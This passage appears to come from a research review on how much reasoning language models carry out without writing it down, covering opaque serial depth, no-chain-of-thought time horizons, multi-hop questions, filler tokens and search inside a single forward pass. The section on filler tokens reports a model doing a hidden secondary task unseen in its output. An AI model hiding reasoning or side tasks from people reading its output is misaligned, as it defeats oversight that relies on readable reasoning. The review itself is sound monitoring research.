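| Test | Correct, direct answer | Correct, written steps | Change in percentage points |
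|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 14–40% | 74–94% | +54 to +68 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 5–32% | 63–87% | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 69–82% | 71–84% | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82–95% | 86–95% | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 52–74% | 46–85% | −29 to +23 |

Kurtulush had predicted that writing out reasoning before answering would help with maths and make no difference, or do harm, on the mostly factual questions of MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The predicted harm did not appear. Writing out reasoning clearly lowered scores only in programming, where the smallest model fell from 74.4 to 45.7 percent while the largest model rose by 23 points. Kurtulush does not explain the drop. Direct answers were allowed 256 tokens, which was enough to write a short program step by step, so this test compared writing code immediately with explaining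 it first.

The maths results seem to reflect a shortage of serial depth. When the largest model answered GSM8K problems directly, it solved 54 percent of those that needed one calculation but only 7 percent of those that needed seven or more, although there were just 14 of these longer problems. When it wrote out its steps, it solved more than 90 percent of problems, however many calculations they needed. Memorised answers probably don't explain the benefit, because writing out steps still raised the score by between 60 and 65 points on a version of the test with different names and numbers.

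But writing also raised the score on problems with a single calculation, from 54 to 98 percent. A single calculation should not need all 64 of the model's layers, so much of the gain probably comes from something other than added serial depth. Writing also gives the model more total computation, and these models had learned in training to explain their answers. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of written results from the benefit of extra computation. Adding the same number of filler tokens instead would have been a useful control, at least with models trained to use them.

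The measure of depth is also rough, because it counts every calculation in a GSM8K problem, whether or not it needs the result of the one before. Kurtulush calls the maths tests P-complete, but that term applies to problems whose size can grow without limit, and GSM8K problems are designed to take only two to eight steps. The models' high direct scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge may also reflect memorisation if the questions were in the training data, which would leave a chain of thought little to add.

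The study's figures for the programming test are inconsistent. The breakdown by depth implies that the largest model solved about 16 percent of the problems directly, but the main results give 62 percent. The corresponding figures for the maths tests agree.

Kurtulush cites a 2025 analysis by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, which covered more than 100 papers and found that written reasoning helps mainly with maths and symbolic problems. On MMLU, 95 percent of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Such problems often need several dependent steps, but they also need exact intermediate results, which are easier to use once written down. We therefore can't tell from the difference between subjects how much of the benefit comes from serial depth.

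## How much serial reasoning do current models do without writing it down?

Writing out steps helps a model for several reasons, so the size of the benefit is a poor measure of what the model can do without written steps. Researchers can study this more directly by calculating the longest possible chain of unwritten steps from the model's design, or by making the model answer immediately and seeing which questions it still gets right. The calculations give upper limits of thousands of elementary operations. The experiments suggest that a strong model from mid-2026 could link only two or three facts in a row without writing anything down, and that its successor can link four or five.

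### Depth between readable steps

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through a readable step, such as a token of text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything a model does while writing an answer as one large circuit, with a separate copy of the network for each token. They mark the prompt and the written tokens as readable, then look for the longest path between two readable points with no other readable point between them. In a standard transformer, every new token ends one such path and starts another, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, however much the model writes.

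Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a large network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure the depth of the circuit formed by the network's own arithmetic. The shallowest circuit can't be deeper than this, but it may be much shallower. One unit of depth is one elementary operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, or applying a simple function to a single number.

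The first example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

- The first hidden layer has only one input, so there is nothing to add up. It needs one round of multiplication and one to replace negative results, which makes 2.
- The second hidden layer needs one round of multiplication, two to add four products in pairs and one to replace negative results, which makes 4.
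- The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, which makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 4,096 neurons in each hidden layer, each sum would take 12 rounds instead of two, so the depth would be at most 2 + 14 + 13 = 29, only about three times as much for a network about a thousand times wider.

The same method gives much larger figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. At the longest text each model accepts, the depth is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The length of the text, T, makes little difference. For the largest model the formula is

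11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

so doubling the text adds only 20 units. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds. Its figures are about 28 percent higher, because it misses some ways of merging operations.

These units are far smaller than what a person would call a step of reasoning. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers, so each layer accounts for about 170 units, and many of those are steps in adding up long lists of numbers.

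### Which steps count as readable?

The result depends heavily on which points in the computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or considering what training rewarded the text for. They acknowledge that both involve judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training.

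Under their rule, a written token counts as a readable step only if the model first learned to imitate material that people can understand, including prose, computer code and images. The rule also requires that nobody has added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw internal vectors, or modified the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data, such as a code for its internal state.

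The rule deliberately counts tokens as readable even if further training turns a model's reasoning into garbled text that nobody can follow. The measure therefore describes how much unwritten reasoning a design allows, and a low figure doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is clear or honest.

Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens:

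depth ≈ L × (4 × ⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

For 100 layers, vectors of length 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens, this gives a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the text adds 100, doubling the length of the vectors adds 400, and doubling the number of layers adds 9,300. This is why depth closely follows the number of layers across the open models examined.

They also allow a single gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they merge operations wherever they can. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, they get 73 units for each of 22 layers, 79 for each of the four layers that attend to the whole text, and 32 for choosing the output token:

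22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

This is less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model, so figures from the two methods should not be mixed.

Serial depth has grown slowly. In open models it has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If that continues and spending on training keeps growing at its past rate, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three or four years. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a serial depth above 17,000.

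Serial depth is only loosely tied to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest open models, repeats a small normalising procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 units of serial depth in total. Each run takes in just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3, another outlier, is less clear-cut. Its extra depth comes from layers related to Gated DeltaNet, whose updates can track a changing state, and Sheffield and colleagues find that somewhat concerning.

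### Answers without written reasoning

We can infer little from a ceiling of 9,300 operations about how many useful steps a trained model takes, so experimenters ask models to answer at once, without written reasoning. A correct answer is evidence of serial reasoning only if the model reached it through a series of steps in successive layers, each using the result of the one before. The model may instead have recalled the answer, as most people recall 7 × 8, or done a great deal of work in parallel, as when it multiplies two long numbers, a problem that shallow circuits can solve.

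One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this for answers given without a chain of thought, using 37 sets of problems, most of which need only a one-token answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

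The estimate for Astra is rough because the problems were too easy. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the sets, and its success rate fell so gradually with task length that fitting the usual curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours for one-token answers. To correct for this, the analysts added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Commenters objected that the data don't support a score of zero on two-hour problems, and that Astra might well solve half of those lasting two to four hours.

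A single figure also hides very large differences between tasks. The last column below gives the estimated horizon for each kind of problem separately.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 correct | Astra correct | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
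| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Across the 16 sets for which a separate horizon makes sense, the median horizon is two to three minutes, close to the overall figure for GPT-5.5. Astra can solve many maths problems that take people 20 minutes, but it fails most KenKen puzzles that take people less than a minute.

Human time is a poor guide to serial depth, because a transformer can do many operations in parallel that people do one at a time. A problem that takes a person 20 minutes may therefore need only a few layers, and the model may solve familiar kinds of maths problem partly by recall. The horizon is a useful measure of how much human effort a single pass can replace, but it doesn't measure serial depth.

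Chains of look-ups seem closer to a test of serial steps. GPT-5.5 got 63 percent of the chains right, and Astra got all of them right, including those with ten links. But if the prompt lists all the links, a network can follow ten of them in four rounds by using the doubling method.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Doubling is much less useful when the links are facts stored in the model's weights. The model would have to combine facts before identifying which ones the question needs, and there are far too many possible combinations. Multi-hop questions, which string together several such facts, are therefore a better test of serial depth.

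In September 2026, an informal test put 24 multi-hop questions to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The models were told not to work anything out and to give the answer as their first token. In one question, they had to name a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in none.

The most informative questions were four versions of one question, which differed in how directly they identified a city. Each asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor the city's airport is named after.

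| How the question identified the city | Astra correct | Sol correct | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

In the last row, having to retrieve Einstein's birthplace first cut the success rate from 62 to 20 percent. This drop is hard to explain by ignorance, because Astra surely knows such a well-known fact. A limit on the number of dependent steps would produce such a drop, because an extra hop at the start delays all the others. The tester picked out seven of the 24 questions, including these four, as the most instructive. Judging by those seven, Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when some facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three.

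The evidence suggests that Astra wasn't reasoning in text hidden from the experimenter. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers from each model, and the answers contained no working. Astra also failed some questions that anyone who knew the facts could answer within two minutes, which would be odd if it were writing out the steps. However, the reasoning token counts come from OpenAI, so they aren't an independent check.

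Recall is an unlikely explanation, since many of the questions were newly invented. Guessing is a more serious concern. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that understood only the last part of the element question could choose among seven elements and be right about one time in seven. Astra's scores of 62 and 70 percent on the intermediate versions are clearly better than that, but its 20 percent on the longest version is not. The test was small and used hand-picked questions, so the number of hops is an estimate from a few examples.

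### Why a later hop can come too late

When a model answers a two-hop question in a single pass, the second hop can use only the layers above the one where the first hop finished. For example, to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the model has to identify the singer and then look up his mother. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes earlier research by Yang and colleagues, who found good evidence that models identify the singer internally, but weaker evidence that they then use him to look up his mother.

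In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues found that the intermediate answer, here the singer, appeared in early layers and the second hop took place in later ones. They then took questions that the models had answered wrongly and copied internal vectors from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process them again. This corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers. In those cases the model had the information it needed, but not early enough.

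Suppose each hop takes eight layers. A model with 40 layers then has room for five hops, but only if each begins as soon as the last one ends and the facts it needs are stored in the layers it uses. In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights. If the model stores facts about people's mothers only in layers 10 to 18 and doesn't identify the singer until layer 20, it can't look up his mother, even though half of its layers are still to come. To look up any fact after any other, it would have to store many of its facts at more than one depth.

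Besides missing the second hop, models can fail to combine facts they have recalled. Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The two retrievals don't depend on each other, so the chain is only two steps long. To see what the model had worked out at each point, they converted its internal vectors into the tokens they most resembled, a method known as the logit lens. When the models answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared among these tokens, but their sum did not.

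### What filler tokens add

In the same experiments, Brauer and colleagues placed filler tokens between the question and the answer. In theory, these add parallel computation but do not raise the limit on serial depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) applies the same limit to models trained to carry out their reasoning steps internally, since they also answer in one pass.

Earlier commercial models gained nothing from filler, but Ryan Greenblatt found that recent ones, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, benefit from it even without being trained to use it. Brauer and colleagues report that counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 percent. In their own tests, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61 to 70 percent on questions about the last letter of a name, such as a place name, that the model first had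 to identify, and from 31 to 61 percent on systems of equations.

That last result may not be the large gain in serial reasoning that it appears to be. One problem gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, among other equations, and the model must find 3da − 79. The natural chain of values is 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164, each depending on the one before. When Brauer and colleagues read the internal vectors, they found that these values appeared in the same order of layers with or without filler. Without filler, the whole chain appeared at the position of the answer, with later values in higher layers. With 25 dots, the chain was spread over many positions, but later values still appeared in higher layers. When the model wrote out its working, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down.

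Filler therefore seems to help a model make better use of a limited number of layers. It gives the model more positions at each layer in which to hold and process intermediate values, so the model is less likely to lose one. The answer depends on information in the dots. When Brauer and colleagues copied the cached results for 100 dots from one equation problem into another, the model changed its answer in about 35 percent of cases, and in 6 percent it gave the answer to the problem the dots came from.

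Some gains from filler don't come from extra work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with up to 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the choice of tokens. In one multiplication experiment, the open model Qwen3-235B still benefited when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the computation at those positions can't have been work on the problem. In a larger Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy to nearly zero, apparently because the model abandoned the short answer format.

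Baherwani and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second, hidden task of making its output satisfy an arithmetic condition while it answered the main question. With filler, it could do this without losing accuracy on the main question. This is expected if filler adds parallel computation, since the model can then work on both tasks at once without a longer chain of steps.

Filler helps Astra too, raising its score on competition maths from 77 percent to about 89 percent when 500 filler numbers were added. If Astra had already been solving these problems as well as its depth allowed, the extra positions should have made no difference. So at least some of its failures without filler must have a cause other than limited depth.

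### Do models use all their layers?

Several of these results suggest that models often fail before they run out of layers. In Biran and colleagues' experiment, many wrong answers became right when information reached a lower layer, even though the model had the same number of layers. DeepSeek V3 solved twice as many systems of equations with filler, which doesn't add layers either. The main problem in such cases is that the right information isn't at the position and layer where the model needs it. Better training could partly fix this.

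The skills a model learns for reasoning in text do not seem to be available to it within a single pass. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) examines models built to make decisions in one pass. They do nearly as well as they can on questions that need no written reasoning and make most of their errors on the rest. Training such a model from one that had already learned to think before answering brought no improvement. The 9-billion-parameter versions with and without that earlier training both scored 90.1 percent on realistic tasks, and the version that had learned to reason did worse on questions about the final state of something after a series of changes.

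The history of time horizons also suggests that earlier models left some of their depth unused. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a prediction the same team made before Astra appeared, using data from 2019 to April 2026. They predicted that the horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. That rise is much faster than the growth of depth in open models, so some of it must come from more knowledge, better parallel methods and better use of existing layers.

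Astra's sudden improvement is harder to interpret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. That would fit well with a rise from two or three hops to four or five. The rise would also fit a model of similar depth that can look up a fact at more than one point in its computation. Some reports suggest that Astra runs the same layers more than once, which might let it do this. OpenAI has not published enough about the design to show which explanation is right.

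## Can a network search within a single pass?

A model that can link four or five facts in one forward pass has enough depth for a short search. But search involves alternatives, and a chain in which each fact leads to only one other has none. To find out whether a network weighs alternatives, researchers have to look at how it arrives at its answers.

### What would count as search

Search inside a network would have four parts that experimenters can test for:

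1. The network represents more than one candidate, such as two possible moves.
2. It evaluates each candidate by working out where it leads and how well that serves the goal.
3. It compares the evaluations.
4. Its output depends on the comparison, so that changing the evaluation of one candidate inside the network can change the choice.

An amortised policy can give the same output without the second part. A chess network might attack two pieces at once with a knight because such attacks usually win something, without working out the opponent's replies. It would still assign a probability to every legal move, so the presence of several candidates is weak evidence of search. Look-ahead falls between an amortised policy and search, because the network works out the consequences of a move along one line of play but doesn't necessarily compare that line with others.

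Finding a future move in a network's internal vectors isn't enough either. A probe, a small classifier trained to read particular information from the vectors, may pick up something the network never uses. Activation patching, which Li, Guo and Andreas used on shuffles, is a stronger test. Researchers copy part of the internal state from one run into another and check whether the output changes.

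### Exploring many routes at once

A network of fixed depth can still search because it can follow many branches in parallel. Suppose that roads lead from S to A and B. The road from A continues through C and D to G, and the road from B continues through E and F to H. Someone trying one road at a time to get from S to G might go all the way to H before turning back. A network can instead keep a list, for every place, of the places it leads to. In each round, it finds the farthest place on each list and adds that place's own list to the end.

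| Place | Starting list | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C, D | C, D, G |
| B | E | E, F | E, F, H |
| C | D | D, G | D, G |
| D | G | G | G |
| E | F | F, H | F, H |
| F | H | H | H |

After two rounds, A's list contains the goal and B's does not, so the network can choose the road to A. This is the same doubling method that can combine a thousand swaps in ten rounds. More branches require more room for lists but not more rounds.

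### When the next step depends on the last result

Doubling works in this example because the input lists every road. In chess, the input shows only the current position, and the network has to work out later ones from the rules. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30³ = 27,000 lines of three moves and about 22 billion lines of seven. No network is large enough to represent every position that might arise.

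Chess programs examine only the promising positions. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest, uses Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses the estimates collected so far to decide which position to examine next. Examining 400 positions can take 400 network runs in sequence, because each choice of position may depend on the results of all the earlier runs.

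Extra width can sometimes replace a chain of serial steps, but the width required can quickly become impractically large. Suppose that a puzzle requires 40 yes-or-no choices, that a wrong choice shows immediately, and that the question at each step depends on all the earlier choices. Someone who makes the choices in order needs at most 80 tests. A machine that prepares for every possible sequence in parallel has to cover 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Unless the puzzle has a shortcut, a network of fixed depth can avoid needing that much width only by guessing which branches matter, using a learned policy in place of part of the search.

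### Routes through trees and graphs

Small networks trained on artificial puzzles provide the most detailed evidence, because researchers can trace almost everything they do. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find routes through trees, which are branching diagrams with only one route from the root to any other point. The input listed the links of a 16-point tree in random order, followed by the goal and the root. The network had to write the route from the root to the goal, one point at a time. It got the whole route right for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

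To write the first step correctly, the network must work out where each branch leads, and it does this backwards from the goal. Its first layer attaches to each point the name of its parent, the point just above it in the tree. Each later layer looks up the parent of the point reached so far, so the network climbs one link per layer, and five links at most. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of the attention head in one layer with its output on a different tree that had the same point at that distance above the goal. If the head's output encodes only that point, the swap should not hurt performance, and it barely did on routes of up to five links.

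On longer routes, the network also climbs from several other points at once. It stores the resulting pieces of route at positions it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas, and joins them to the piece that ends at the goal. Replacing the stored pieces with ones from another tree did not affect the choice of next step on routes of up to four links, but clearly affected it on routes of more than five. If this method also fails, the network falls back on a rule of thumb and favours next steps that are not dead ends.

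Climbing the tree from the goal partly avoids search, because each node has only one parent and the network never has to compare alternatives.

That shortcut does not work on the graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024), because several links can lead into a point as well as out of it. The network has to name the next point on a route from a start to a goal. In random graphs the goal is usually only a link or two away, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues therefore generated graphs that required looking up to 20 links ahead and could not be solved by rules of thumb. A six-layer network trained on these graphs was almost perfect on new ones with up to 41 points.

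To find out how the network worked, they changed individual attention weights, recorded which changes affected the answer, and used this to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 inputs. In nearly all of them, the trained network built lists of reachable points and merged them, much as in the road example. The same analysis did not find this method in an untrained network. The trained network did not always merge the longest lists available, so its reach grew more slowly than doubling allows. A network trained to look up to 12 links ahead could look 13 or 14 links ahead, but no further.

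This is the clearest case of real search in a single pass, since the choice of next point depends on which neighbour leads to the goal. But training networks to do this was hard. As the graphs grew, the share of eight-layer networks that learned the task fell almost to zero, and on graphs of 31 points bigger networks were no more reliable than small ones. Lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason, because five doublings are enough to look 32 links ahead. Saparov and colleagues concluded that larger models will not learn to search robustly through standard training, though they tested only tiny networks and acknowledged that much larger ones might.

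The choice of training examples seems to be a large part of the problem. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point and the goal lies at the end of one. It reports that training on a suitable range of difficulties can produce near-perfect planning over at least 15 steps in one pass, even in small networks. When every training puzzle required the same number of steps and the only feedback was whether the answer was right, both small networks and pretrained language models learned to plan over far fewer steps. A plausible reason is that looking two links ahead is no better than guessing when the branches are ten links long, so training has no small improvement to build on.

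Getting the right answer does not prove that a network has searched, even when the problem involves a graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers could tell almost perfectly whether a route connected two points on a grid, but did badly on graphs made of separate chains. The proposed explanation is that the network can give each point on a grid something like map coordinates. If every link leads right or up, for example, the network can tell whether a route exists by comparing the two points' coordinates, without tracing the route.

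### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test because nobody designs the training data to teach one particular method. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's network learned to look ahead, studying it without the search program that normally surrounds it. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Developers trained it to match the moves chosen by Monte Carlo tree search, so it was trained as an amortised policy.

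They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning first move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network could solve and a weaker version could not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the checkmate is the third. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move.

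For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied Leela's internal state for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. At layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 percent. The next most influential square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would have lowered it only to about 37 percent.

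One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single connection had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 percent, or worse. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares between which a knight, bishop or rook could move. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, so that the network could not work out what the piece would do there. This had an effect at least as large in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. A probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent when applied to an untrained network.

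These tests show that Leela's network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network gave two lines roughly equal chances. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to begin the other line. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line. Part of this result is automatic, because the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the rest. But choosing between scores that depend on later moves is a simple comparison, so this is reasonable evidence of search over two short lines.

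Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. A probe for the seventh move performed poorly, though better than on an untrained network, so seven moves seems close to the limit.

### Why strong play does not settle the matter

Networks can play chess extremely well without a search program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They trained a 16-layer transformer on the resulting 15 billion estimates to predict Stockfish's estimate for any position and move. The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation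 can't explain this score.

However, choosing a move takes about 30 passes, one for each legal move. An ordinary program runs the network on each move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes this as a value look-up one move deep. The network only evaluates the moves, and it could do so by looking ahead or by recognizing very accurately which positions tend to win. A playing strength of 2895 is compatible with both.

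The network's mistakes are more informative than its rating. In overwhelmingly won positions, several moves have almost the same predicted chance of winning, and the network may switch between ways to win without completing any of them. A player who had found a forced checkmate would carry it out. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them seemed certain to win, so the network's rating partly reflects Stockfish's help.

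They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5 percent with 8 layers, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. If the network were using each extra layer to look further ahead, 32 layers should have raised accuracy. But the deeper networks were also narrower, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the added depth.

Adding tree search still makes a network play much better. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's network had a rating of 2292 when it chose moves in one pass and 2858 when it used 400 steps of tree search. By the standard Elo formula, the version with search would score about 96 percent against the one-pass version.

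### When the network finds the move and plays another

Even when Leela's network looks ahead successfully, the result does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the network's internal state after each layer into move preferences. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described also appeared in these puzzles.

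Most of the rejected moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned to favor safe moves in general. When they adjusted the internal state so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. Favoring safety has some benefit, because the last layer improves the network's play overall. In their tournament, the full network earned a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for moves read from the second-to-last layer.

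In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose. Sandmann and colleagues had to run the network again on each new position to get those ratings, so one more pass for each of the two moves would have been enough to correct nearly all the mistakes. Within a single pass, learned habits sometimes override look-ahead even when the look-ahead is right.

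### Planned rhymes

Language models rarely face problems as well defined as chess, but rhyme does constrain how a line of verse can end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". At the line break before the second line, its internal state already contained features for "rabbit" and "habit". A feature is a pattern in the internal vectors that stands for a recognisable idea. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

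The model had therefore prepared an ending and chosen earlier words to suit it. This took several passes, since the passes for later tokens read the planned word from the key-value cache. Only the choice of ending at the line break is a candidate for search within a single pass. Two possible endings were present there, which meets the first criterion, but the model may have recalled them only because they rhyme. The experiment does not show that it compared the lines they would lead to.

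The evidence from smaller open models is mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, solved the same poetry task by choosing the rhyme only when it reached the rhyming word. On programming tasks it sometimes planned and sometimes did not, even on similar problems. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that adding a vector for a particular rhyme at the end of the first line could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This shows that later words respond to rhyme information placed there, but it is weaker evidence that the models put such information there themselves.

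Model size may explain some of the disagreement. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the rhyme word better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this advantage grew from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also found stronger planning in larger models.

The most thorough attempt to repeat the original result on open models failed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used methods similar to those of Lindsey and colleagues to look for a planned rhyme at the line break in 8,640 lines of verse. Changing the features there strongly affected the next word but had no effect on the rhyme. The models were probably hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the failure does not refute the original finding. The study also could not rule out planning that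 its tools fail to detect. The evidence for planned rhymes is still strong for one model, but it is uncertain whether language models in general plan them.

### Shallow search or many learned patterns?

The chess results could mean that Leela's network carries out a real but shallow search, or that it has learned thousands of tactical patterns that extend a few moves ahead. Some of Cruz's findings favour patterns. The important head in layer 12 responds strongly when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move lands elsewhere, but much less to other sequences. It is also most active in lines that end in checkmate, while a different head does more in lines that do not. A general procedure for looking ahead would have no obvious need for such specialised heads.

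Yet the same head appears to respond to the same sequence whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. A rule that works at any point in a line can combine with others to follow lines the network has never seen. Ordinary search programs also consist of fixed rules applied many times, so there is no sharp boundary between a flexible set of patterns and a limited search. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish between the two.

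Unfamiliar positions provide another test, because patterns learned in training should fail where they don't apply. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network and tested it on positions very unlike its training data. It still chose legal moves consistently and found good ones in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search explicitly. The network had evidently learned more than a list of familiar positions, but the results do not show how much of its skill came from looking ahead.

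The graph networks search many routes at once within a forward pass, and Leela's network probably compares a few short lines in some positions. The strongest version of the objection from recurrence, that a forward pass cannot search at all, is therefore wrong. These results don't rule out a weaker version, because none of these networks has been shown to carry out a long search in which each result determines what to examine next.

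### Can the search take a new goal?

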